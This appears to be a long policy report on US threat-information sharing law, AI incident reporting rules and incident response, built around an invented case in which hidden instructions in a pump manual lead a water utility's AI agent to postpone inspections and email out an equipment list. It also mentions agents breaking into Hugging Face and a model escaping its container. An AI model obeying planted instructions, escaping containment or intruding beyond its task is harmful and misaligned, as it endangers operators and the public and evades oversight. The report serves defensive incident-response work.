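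Events that never leave the developer's own network are the least certain to count as cybersecurity threats. The agent that wrote files into OpenAI's software store in May was working on OpenAI's own computer, on a task OpenAI had set. Whether its action was "unauthorised" depends on what permissions the company thinks it gave. If an agent deletes a database that it had permission to delete, that is a malfunction and may not be a cybersecurity threat. Yet security specialists most want reports of these near misses, and a developer that shared one would also have to consider that prosecutors may use indicators in computer-crime cases.

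Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, sees a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. Daniel, whose group of companies exchanges threat intelligence, would still like Congress to add terms for things like distillation. Uncertainty alone may stop a cautious company from sharing. Experts told GAO that doubts about liability were a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

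### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it did so on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down much of the government. Its protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the law that restored them until 30 January 2026. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to the end of September. Another temporary funding law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

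Sharing was still legal during the lapses, and data that companies had shared earlier kept its protection. But Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned in the first week that the loss of protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims, public disclosure and regulatory use might discourage new sharing. Congress later made the February extension retroactive to 30 September 2025. This helped companies that had kept sharing, but their lawyers could not have relied on it in October.

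CNAS quotes a congressional staff member who thought expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Nobody appears to have measured a fall of that size. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. One reason may be that centres also have membership contracts, which don't expire with the Act. FS-ISAC operated for 16 years before the Act.

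Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. This is weaker evidence against the Act than it may sound, because the Act was in force when he spoke and had been for all but about six weeks of the previous year, and his organisation consists of companies that had already decided to share. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, and the AI-ISAC would be a new organisation whose members might include AI developers with no habit of sharing. The CNAS article, which Daniel co-wrote in March, predicted that sharing would decline sharply if the Act disappeared altogether.

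The Congressional Research Service also warns that companies might stop buying security services from each other if the Act's explicit permission to monitor a client's network expired. Two short lapses are a poor test of that prediction, because few companies would cancel a contract over a gap they expected Congress to close.

The outcome was still undecided on 5 December 2026, six days before the deadline. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, had taken a first procedural step towards a package that would combine temporary funding with the annual defence bill. He said the text might appear that weekend. Representative Joe Courtney expected the temporary funding to run into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over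 FY ‘26*. The package could renew the 2015 Act for years if it keeps a clause from the House's defence bill, or for a few months if negotiators attach the Act to the temporary funding, as they did in September. If neither the package nor another bill renews the Act in time, the protections will lapse for a third time.

### The dispute over renewal

Section 1706 of the defence bill that the House passed would extend the Act through 2035 and add legal definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also require new guidance, deal with AI that companies use purely for cybersecurity, and oblige the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time. The new guidance could settle whether an agent's unprompted break-in counts as a threat, which a definition of AI alone would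 not.

On 1 November, 35 associations representing banks, airlines, hospitals, water utilities and other businesses asked the negotiators to keep the clause. They argued that how fast defenders can act depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that an earlier letter from several associations had called the Gold Eagle clearinghouse "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. These groups represent companies the Act protects from lawsuits, so they would favour renewal even if it did little for security. They are still well placed to know what their members' lawyers advise.

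The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if Congress added an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He cited FBI agents visiting Twitter's headquarters as an example. He objects partly because of CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms treated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

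Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials. The Act already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat, but that would not satisfy Paul, because an official who asks a platform to delete a post is not using the Act. Paul's amendment would regulate a different activity, and he is using a popular bill to get it passed.

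Peters has introduced two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one without changes and one that would also have covered the first lapse retroactively. In 2025, the House homeland security committee unanimously approved a similar extension that would also make some amendments to the law and rename it. None of these has become law. In July, the Senate failed by a vote of 50 to 46 to open debate on the defence bill, for reasons concerning Iran and military spending.

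The Democrats won the midterm elections, so Paul's power to delay will probably shrink in January. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* names Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsors Peters's plain ten-year extension, as the committee's next chair. Daniel would prefer a medium-length renewal, which would protect companies now and oblige Congress to revisit the definitions once it knows more about AI. A ten-year extension would give a new centre more certainty but remove the pressure to update the law.

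### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act works best for a single piece of technical information, such as an address or a flaw. Executives and officials also need to discuss broader matters, such as which hospitals would fail if one cloud company went down. From 2006 they held these discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a DHS framework for meetings between government and industry. DHS exempted these meetings from the federal law that normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and publish their papers.

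DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025. About 15 months later it created a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Like CIPAC, it gives companies and officials a formal place to discuss cyber and physical threats. But according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the liability protections that companies had valued most in CIPAC. Those protections had let executives discuss incidents in a group without fearing antitrust claims or trouble with regulators.

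Errol Weiss, the security chief of the Health-ISAC, says that the government needs to deal with these risks before companies will speak openly about sensitive incidents. The 2015 Act offers partial protection while it is in force. If a hospital tells an ANCHOR-CI meeting about a flaw in its AI scheduling system, it can argue that the flaw is an indicator, though it would also have to check that the meeting is an approved way to share with the government. An AI centre would also need members to say when all their competitors depend on the same supplier, and to suggest how they should respond. The Act may not protect that discussion, because it is business strategy as much as threat data.

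### Compulsory reports

Voluntary sharing leaves the government with an incomplete picture, so Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA, which must write the detailed rule, missed a deadline in October 2025, and the final text has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. California, New York and the European Union have also adopted laws about incidents involving AI itself.

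| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (rule not yet final) | Companies in the 16 critical sectors, except most small businesses | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after it pays a ransom |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if somebody is in imminent danger |
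| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, effective January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Serious safety incidents, on a model close to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as safety equipment in water and power supply | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
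| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems, with those for critical infrastructure delayed until December 2027. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

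The American laws leave gaps in who must report. CIRCIA applies to the organisation that suffers an incident, whether or not AI was involved. The California and New York laws apply to the company that built the model, which may not know what happened at a customer's plant. A software firm that buys a model and turns it into a maintenance agent for water utilities may have no duty under any of the three, unless it suffers an incident of its own or trains very large models.

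The thresholds also exclude many of the cases from which others could learn most. CIRCIA covers only incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality or availability, a serious effect on safety, or something similarly severe. The two late inspections and leaked list that resulted from the altered manual in the invented case might not qualify. The model's developer would not have to report the incident to California, because nobody was hurt.

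It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report even the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in caused no injury, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if a model had used deception to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also exempts deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so its lawyers and the state could disagree about whether the exemption applied. The EU's voluntary code is stricter here, since it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

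### Why a report may not become a warning

Other companies learn of a report to a regulator only if the regulator passes information on. The Congressional Research Service describes CIRCIA's reports as occasional and one-way, in contrast to the continual exchange in all directions that the 2015 Act allows. Officials use reports mainly to understand what has happened across the country, whereas sharing is meant to tell engineers at other utilities what to check right away.

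CIRCIA goes further than the AI laws in connecting reporting to sharing. If a report concerns a continuing threat, CISA must review it at once for indicators that it can make anonymous, and must send those to others, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile. The statute sets no deadline in hours for the resulting alert. CISA will need enough analysts to find the urgent cases among routine reports, and Daniel says the agency has already been issuing fewer alerts because it has less money and staff.

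California's SB 53 creates a slower route for sharing information. It exempts developers' reports from public-records requests, which makes developers less afraid to be frank. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary, which can show that a type of failure is becoming more common but comes too late to stop an attack under way. The office may pass reports to the federal government and other state officials, but the law does not set up an alert service for hospitals or power companies.

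The reporting deadlines are long compared with the attacks. Some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours, while CIRCIA's deadline is 72 hours. California's 15-day deadline is almost twice the median time an ARTEX console stayed online. Shorter deadlines would not necessarily help, because staff would have to fill in forms while still trying to remove the intruder, and the first reports would contain more mistakes.

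Companies also write more cautiously for a regulator. A compulsory report has legal consequences, so lawyers check it and tend to leave out guesses. By contrast, a warning to other utilities may be largely a guess, such as "we think the manual came from the supplier's own website". CIRCIA protects reports filed under it from public-records requests and limits their use in lawsuits and by regulators, which should make companies somewhat less guarded.

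Congress could combine the two systems by making some sharing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service mentions security firms, cloud companies, hospitals and banks as candidates. Such a rule would discourage companies from taking warnings without contributing any. But a company that shares only because it has to may send large amounts of data with little explanation.

For now a company has to handle both the report to CISA and the warning to other companies itself. The utility's supervisor discovered the changed schedule at 9:30 on a Thursday. If the incident were serious enough for CIRCIA and the utility recognised this at once, its report would be due by 9:30 on Sunday. CISA would then have to read it, remove the identifying details and find the other owners of the same pump. If the utility also telephoned the water industry's own centre on Thursday morning, the centre could tell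 those owners to check their copies of the manual before the weekend.

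## Incident response when an AI system is attacked or misbehaves

While its centre warns others about the altered pump manual, the water utility must handle its own incident. Its AI agent holds valid passwords, the maintenance schedule contains changes that nobody approved, and the software vendor has some of the evidence. Security staff would normally follow a playbook, but most playbooks assume that an intruder has broken in.

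*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current guidance for organisations of any size or industry. It divides incident response into six functions. Under Govern, Identify and Protect, an organisation decides who is in charge, finds out which systems it has and secures them. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The 2012 edition described a cycle that ended with a review, because most incidents were then over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition advises staff to share many lessons as soon as they learn them.

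The guidance barely mentions AI. It also contains few detailed procedures, since these now change too often for one fixed document. Two other groups have written procedures for AI systems. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is for security staff who know little about AI. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, follows NIST's six functions more closely.

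### Preparation

Someone must have the authority to switch off an AI system. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior managers may reserve that decision for themselves when a critical service is involved. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, lawyers give advice, and the press office is told.

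This division leaves out the person who runs the plant, so a water utility would have to add its operations manager, who knows what depends on the agent. A small utility may have no AI engineer. The operator on night duty needs permission to suspend the agent without calling anyone for approval, because the agent runs overnight.

Staff can only suspend systems they know about. The coalition recommends an inventory of models, datasets, prompts and the other software these systems rely on. For an agent, the inventory should also list every account and digital key it can use, since an administrator will have to revoke them one by one. The inventory will miss some AI use. *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), warns of "shadow AI", such as an engineer using a public chatbot for troubleshooting without approval.

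### Detecting wrong behaviour without a break-in

NIST's definition of an incident covers events that endanger, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and events that violate law or policy. An AI agent that postpones an inspection by mistake may not have caused an incident under this definition if it had permission to change the schedule and nobody had written a rule against postponing inspections.

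OWASP's broader definition includes any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or riskier outcomes. One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw makes a similar distinction for Google's staff between incidents that affect a system's security and those that concern a model's output and logic. A utility would do better to start its response under the broad definition, because at first it will not know the cause.

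In November 2024 WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, told its members about a DHS framework for AI in critical infrastructure. *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (WaterISAC, 2024) lists monitoring the performance and impact of AI systems as one of operators' five responsibilities. The Coalition for Secure AI's list of what to record for this purpose includes each prompt and answer, the model's version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used, with a session number that links them.

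These records help only if something produces an alert. The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection starts by scanning text for known malicious patterns and ends if it finds none. An attacker who rewords the instruction to avoid those patterns would not trigger the response.

A simple rule about what the agent does may work better. The utility could set an alarm for any safety inspection that moves by more than 30 days and for any email from the agent to a new address. Ordinary software can check both without understanding the manual. In the invented case, the alarm would have gone off at 2:10 on Tuesday morning instead of two days later, when a crew had nothing to do. The rule would cause some false alarms, such as when a planner has good reason to ask the agent to move an inspection, but far fewer than a filter that reads every document for suspicious language.

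AI developers have also discovered incidents by chance. The Coalition for Secure AI recounts a case from Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, in which a researcher learned from an unexpected email that the model he was testing had escaped its container, the closed environment in which it ran.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

OWASP lists signs that may help staff work out what has happened. A model that gets worse at recognising one class of things, or that changes after training on new data, may have learned from poisoned data. Missing model files or unauthorised logins suggest an ordinary break-in. OWASP lists a model file whose fingerprint no longer matches the original under both kinds of attack, so a mismatch shows that the file has changed but not which kind of attack changed it.

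Many incidents involve both the AI model and the software around it. MathGPT, an experimental program, used a language model to write and run code that solved mathematical problems. Researchers entered a prompt that made it reveal a secret key. The attack worked because the prompt manipulated the model and the surrounding software ran the model's code with too little isolation. An AI specialist or a security specialist working alone would have seen only part of the problem.

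Rerunning the task may not reveal the cause, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. Suppose an instruction hidden in a document works in 30% of attempts. If staff rerun the task five times, there is a 17% chance that every run will look normal (0.7⁵). With ten runs, the chance falls to 3% (0.7¹⁰). One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the document.

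The order of events is often more informative. If several customers had trouble the day after the vendor updated the model, staff should suspect the update first. If only one customer's agent misbehaved, minutes after it read a new manual, they should suspect the manual. An email to an unknown address also points to an attack, since a scheduling error would not normally send data outside the organisation.

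Staff should suspend the agent and save its records whether it was attacked or malfunctioned, so they need not establish the cause first. The cause matters more for the next steps. In an attack, staff should assume that the intruder may be reading their email, use the telephone instead, and look for other ways the intruder could get in. After a malfunction, the vendor's other customers may have the same fault and need a warning just as urgently.

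NIST plans separate guidance for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction, with the second focusing on harm to national security and public safety. The split makes sense for specialists, but a supervisor who has just found a strange change in a schedule can't know which document to open, so both would need the same first page.

### Saving evidence and revoking permissions

After an ordinary computer break-in, investigators copy disks and network logs. For an AI system, they also need the user's prompts, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the documents the system read, its settings, its version and its exact output. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses the exact output because the system may not produce it again. Since storage is limited, it advises organisations to decide at the design stage which records to keep. For an agent that reads text, privacy may be a bigger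 obstacle than storage. If the agent reads 100,000 documents a month at 50 kilobytes each, the text takes up only 5 gigabytes, but it may include customers' names and staff medical notes.

The coalition recommends making copies before containing the incident. One of its containment measures for a model with a memory is to reset the memory and delete the conversation history, which would destroy the best evidence if done first. But copying first is risky when an agent is sending out data, because it would continue to do so while an administrator copies files. Staff can avoid both problems by first removing the agent's access to email and other tools, which changes nothing inside the agent, then copying everything, and only then clearing its memory.

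Closing the agent's window does not take away its access. The agent may have passwords, access tokens that remain valid for hours after a password change, tasks scheduled to run at midnight, and other agents it has started. The administrator has to cancel each of these in the system that accepts or runs it, such as the mail server or the scheduling program.

Software can cut off an agent faster than a person can, and Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment. OpenAI's agents took nearly three actions a minute at Hugging Face, so they could have taken about 40 more during a 15-minute phone call. A utility's software could suspend the agent after a second postponed safety inspection. But an attacker who learns of this limit could trigger it to shut the agent down. That would do a lot of harm only if staff couldn't manage without the agent for a day.

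Analysts can also spread an attack while investigating it. The coalition warns that attackers may target AI tools for analysing evidence. If an analyst asks another AI assistant to summarise the altered manual, that assistant receives the same hidden instructions, so it should run in isolation with no access to email.

### Working without the AI system

A utility may not have a spare for an AI system that helps run an essential service, so it may not be able to disconnect that system as easily as a bank can replace an infected laptop. Thapa and colleagues point out that much AI-security research assumes people can test a system offline and inspect the model, whereas infrastructure operators must keep their service running with models that a vendor controls.

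One of the 16 policy options in GAO's November 2026 assessment is a "fallback" for critical cybersecurity functions. GAO uses the term for a predefined alternative, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for when an AI system fails, becomes unavailable or produces results inconsistent with its purpose. Another option would require human authorisation for consequential actions that AI starts. A third option would restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has been certified.

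GAO presents these as options rather than recommendations, and had in mind AI that defends computers, such as a tool that blocks suspicious traffic. The same reasoning applies to maintenance, where a calendar that books a pump inspection every six months is a rule-based fallback. It would miss a pump that is wearing out early, but malicious instructions in a manual wouldn't affect it.

A fallback needs people who can still do the work. If the planner who used to keep the schedule by hand has retired, the utility may have a written manual procedure but no one who can carry it out. GAO's options also include maintaining the workforce's existing cybersecurity skills. A utility could likewise maintain its planners' scheduling skills by having them run the schedule without the agent for one day every few months.

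Human authorisation would have stopped the two postponements in the invented case if the planner had checked them carefully. OpenAI and other developers added user confirmations after researchers showed that text on a web page could make the Operator agent send out private data. But if an agent proposes 200 changes a day and the planner spends 30 seconds on each, she will spend 100 minutes approving them and will probably stop reading. It is better to ask her only about changes to safety inspections.

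Even a careful person may approve an unsafe action that an AI system proposes. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker alters a document that a power company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. Human approval is a better safeguard when the person can check the proposal against something the AI system did not supply, such as the original paper manual.

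The order of steps changes if an agent controls machinery directly. Revoking its access halfway through an operation could leave a valve open or a tank filling. An operator should first take over the pumps at the control panel, confirm that the readings are safe, and then revoke the agent's access.

### Restoring a trusted model

After an ordinary virus infection, staff often wipe the computer and reinstall it from a clean backup. The equivalent in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework is to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it on trusted data, then test it before full use. Nelson and colleagues add that staff should check backups for tampering before using them.

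This works if somebody has altered the model. To make alterations easier to spot, the coalition published a method for signing model files on the same day as its response framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but a developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned model. If staff discover in November that an attacker planted a hidden trigger in the training data in March, they can't trust any version trained on that data.

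Restoring an earlier version of the model may not help after a prompt injection. The attack didn't change the utility's model, so the restored version may follow the same instructions the next time it reads the manual. Staff have to remove the manual from everywhere the agent could find it, including summaries in its memory, and restrict what the agent may do. Even then, a differently worded instruction in another document may work.

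Restoring the model also doesn't reverse what the agent has done. Staff have to go through its actions since the attack began and decide which to undo. Loading an old copy of the schedule is quicker, but somebody must then re-enter the legitimate changes people have made since.

### When the vendor holds the evidence

Most utilities will rent their agent from a software company, which may rent the model from a developer. The utility sees the agent's actions, but the prompts, the model's version and perhaps the agent's memory are on other companies' servers. The utility can't copy the model's weights, and it can go back to an earlier version only if the vendor still offers one.

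The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the computers that run it, and customers responsible for what they feed into the model, for filtering and for detecting incidents. This division becomes unclear when an incident involves both. In the invented case, the customer supplied the bad manual, the vendor's product allowed email to any address, and the developer's model followed the hidden text.

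Nelson and colleagues want contracts to specify who does what, including whether the provider may shut off a service on the customer's behalf and what it may tell other customers. For an AI agent, the contract should also state how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, how soon it will hand them over, and whom the utility can call at night. It should let the utility name the product to its information-sharing centre, because otherwise a lawyer may delay the warning.

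A vendor investigating an incident can compare many customers, so it may notice an attack that looks like a single error to each of them, and it can protect them all with one change. But it also has an interest in blaming the manual rather than its own product. The utility can protect itself by keeping its own record of the agent's actions, in case the vendor doesn't release its records. The utility's mail server and scheduling program already log most of these actions.

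### Gaps in the two guides

OWASP's guide defines AI incidents to include cases with no attacker, such as the Air Canada chatbot case, but its three chapters on particular events all concern attacks, whether on AI systems, their supply chains or companies that provide models. The guide covers AI that controls physical things in a short appendix. A plant manager whose AI agent has made a mistake would find help with preparation and detection, but no chapter on containment.

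The Coalition for Secure AI covers more stages but also says little about keeping an essential service running. Its business continuity advice is four short bullet points, one of which is "Alternative system activation".

The coalition also supplies sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that security software can run. In the playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on where the instruction came from. If it came from a document that the system retrieved, the software filters the document, alerts security staff and records the incident. No step suspends the agent or reverses its actions, so the water utility's pumps would still be awaiting inspection. The sample also uses a "decision" step, which is not in the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so a user would probably have to rewrite the sample before running it.

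Another weakness is that the coalition leaves sharing with outsiders, including information-sharing bodies, until the last phase, after recovery. A utility that followed this order might spend a week restoring its agent before telling anyone else about the manual. Nelson and colleagues give better advice on this point because they treat sharing with an ISAC as part of the response.

### CISA's playbooks

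CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, released in January 2025, covers information sharing but not containment. It comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how these partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information.

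The playbook includes a checklist for partners reporting an incident or vulnerability. It covers a description of the problem, how they detected it, which AI system it affects, and technical details that could help others. A fixed list is useful under pressure because a tired administrator might otherwise forget to include the model's version. The water utility should also volunteer the agent's permissions and the safeguards that failed.

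The playbook is voluntary, and its main readers are JCDC's partners. A town's water department is more likely to call its own sector's centre. The original text predates the agent break-ins of 2026, though CISA promised to update it regularly.

Federal agencies have a separate set of playbooks for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities. CISA published them in November 2021, after a presidential order to produce a standard set for civilian agencies, according to its *New Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks Released*. The AI Action Plan calls for CISA to revise these playbooks, but as of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, no revised edition appears to be public.

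Work on related rules has moved faster. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA had issued practices for responding to AI incidents. CISA has also told civilian agencies to decide which software flaws to fix first using four criteria, including whether an attacker could automate the attack. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* reports that CISA expects AI to leave defenders less time. The directive may prevent some break-ins, but it doesn't cover how to respond when an AI agent misuses its own password.

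### Exercises with AI scenarios

A tabletop exercise would show whether staff can follow such a procedure. Somebody reads out an invented incident step by step, and the participants explain what they would do. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding one every three months with changing scenarios, along with practical drills in which staff search logs and test their containment measures.

CISA built its AI playbook on two such exercises. The first took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The second, in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, simulated an AI incident in the financial sector. The two exercises involved about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries. Cisco, which participated, reports that the second exercise also included infrastructure organisations that already used AI, and was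 meant to test and refine a draft of the playbook.

According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises aimed to find opportunities for sharing information and ways for government and companies to work together. CISA published the lessons in the form of the playbook, but it does not appear to have released an account of what participants got wrong, how long decisions took or which information arrived too late. Outsiders therefore can't tell which parts of the playbook fixed a problem the exercises revealed.

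In October 2026, MeriTalk reported that the council of federal security chiefs was preparing its second government-wide tabletop exercise. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said the exercise was meant to strengthen coordinated incident response. No scenario or results are public, and it is unclear whether the exercise will involve an AI system. The council has also set up a working group on AI security governance.

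A useful exercise for a water utility would measure how many minutes it takes to find and revoke all of the agent's accounts. It would also test whether the planner can produce next week's schedule without the agent, and whether anybody knows the telephone number of the sector's centre.

### The water utility, hour by hour

The fictional utility has one IT administrator, pays an outside security adviser and has prepared fairly well. The table starts on Thursday 12 November, when the supervisor notices the change. The agent has no connection to the pump controls, so water treatment and supply continue normally.

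| Time | What people do | Who decides | What is off | How maintenance continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | A supervisor finds that the agent postponed two inspections on Tuesday | The supervisor, who calls the operations manager | Nothing yet | The agent still runs the schedule |
| 9:40 | The IT administrator revokes the agent's accounts | Operations manager | The agent's access to the schedule, email and manuals | The planner opens Sunday's copy of the schedule |
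| 10:00 | The crew leaves to inspect the two pumps | Operations manager | The agent | On paper, with the previous edition of the manual |
| 10:10 | The administrator copies the logs, memory and manual, and the vendor agrees to keep its records | Security adviser | The agent; automatic deletion of its logs | By hand |
| 10:45 | The logs show that the agent read the new manual, changed the schedule and emailed an equipment list to a stranger | Security adviser, who declares a suspected attack | The agent; all email to that address | By hand |
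| 11:15 | The utility telephones WaterISAC, then the pump's supplier | Operations manager, under a rule that the utility's lawyer approved in advance | The agent | By hand |
| 12:30 | WaterISAC sends an alert to its members | The centre's analysts | The agent | By hand |
| 14:00 | The vendor and the adviser test the manual on an isolated copy of the agent | Security adviser | The agent | By hand |
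| 16:30 | The planner finishes checking every change the agent has made since Monday | Planner | The agent | The planner restores the two inspections and keeps the valid changes |
| 17:00 | The managers review the day | Operations manager | The agent, at least until the following week | A simple calendar books inspections at fixed intervals |

The operations manager suspends the agent ten minutes after the discovery, before anyone knows whether it was attacked or made a mistake. She can do this quickly because the suspension takes up some of the planner's time but doesn't interrupt anyone's water supply. The crew reaches the pumps on the original inspection date. Without the supervisor's question, the pumps would have run unchecked for another six months.

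The leaked list contains the models and locations of the pumps, so the manager also asks staff to check the locks and cameras at each site. Meanwhile, the lawyer considers whether the incident is serious enough to make reporting compulsory.

The utility calls its centre at 11:15 because it then has something that others can use. At 9:40 it could have reported only an odd schedule. By Friday the account would have been more complete, but other utilities would have lost a day. The alert might read:

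> TLP:GREEN. A water utility has found that its AI maintenance agent postponed two pump inspections and emailed an equipment list to an outside address. The utility suspects that hidden instructions in a new edition of a pump manual caused this, but has not confirmed it. If you use such an agent, check for safety inspections it has moved since the start of November and for emails to new addresses. Require a person's approval for such changes. Contact us to find out whether you have the same pump.

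The alert leaves out the utility's name, the exact times and the hidden text. The centre gives the manual's title and fingerprint only to owners of that pump, who can check their copies and delete any that match. Owners who don't use AI should replace the manual too, because an attacker who can insert hidden text can also change the instructions that mechanics read.

A utility with a different pump can still search its schedule for postponed inspections, which a maintenance supervisor can do in a few minutes without security training. It can also change its agent's permissions that afternoon. If it finds nothing wrong, it doesn't need to switch the agent off, but reporting that result still helps the centre work out where the file was altered. If several utilities have the altered file, the attacker probably changed it on the supplier's website. If only one has it, somebody may have tampered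 with that utility's copy.

The afternoon test looks for the cause. The vendor first confirms that the model has not changed since October, which makes a faulty update unlikely. The adviser then gives the isolated agent a dummy schedule and runs the same task ten times with each edition of the manual. The agent postpones an inspection in seven of the ten runs with the new edition and in none with the old one. If the edition made no difference, all seven postponements would occur in runs with the new edition only about once in 650 tries. The adviser tells WaterISAC that the manual was almost certainly the cause, and the centre updates its alert.

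On Friday morning the supplier finds that the file on its website differs from the one its engineers wrote, and takes it down. It can then notify customers who don't belong to the centre. The utility brings its agent back the following week with fewer permissions. The agent can send email only to addresses on a list, and the planner has to approve any changes it suggests to safety inspections.

The response would go worse at a utility without these preparations. If nobody had a list of the agent's accounts, the administrator might cancel its email access but miss its access to the schedule. A vendor that keeps prompts for only 24 hours would already have deleted Tuesday's prompts. A town with no IT staff might have to wait for a contractor, but its supervisor could still restore the two inspections by hand and call the centre.

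## Limits on sharing details of unpatched weaknesses

The water utility could safely warn others within hours because those it warned could protect themselves by deleting one file and changing a few permissions. Many software weaknesses take weeks or months to fix, and until then attackers can also use a precise warning to learn where to look. Security researchers deal with this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the product's maker about the weakness and publish after a fix or a deadline.

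### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that a program for controlling water pumps lets anyone who sends it an oddly formed request log in without a password. She would normally proceed like this:

1. She repeats the attack on her own copy and writes down the steps and the affected version. She usually adds a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw.
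2. She sends all this privately to the maker. If nobody answers, a coordinator such as CISA can help her find the right person.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and works out which versions have it. If the flaw is in a component that other companies use too, somebody has to tell them as well.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
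5. The maker writes a fix and checks that it doesn't stop the pumps.
6. The maker releases the fix with a public notice. The researcher publishes the technical details then or some weeks later.

The deadline exists because a maker that faced no publicity could leave its customers exposed for years. Not everyone follows these steps. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) defended the steps in May, after people published several previously unknown flaws within a few weeks.

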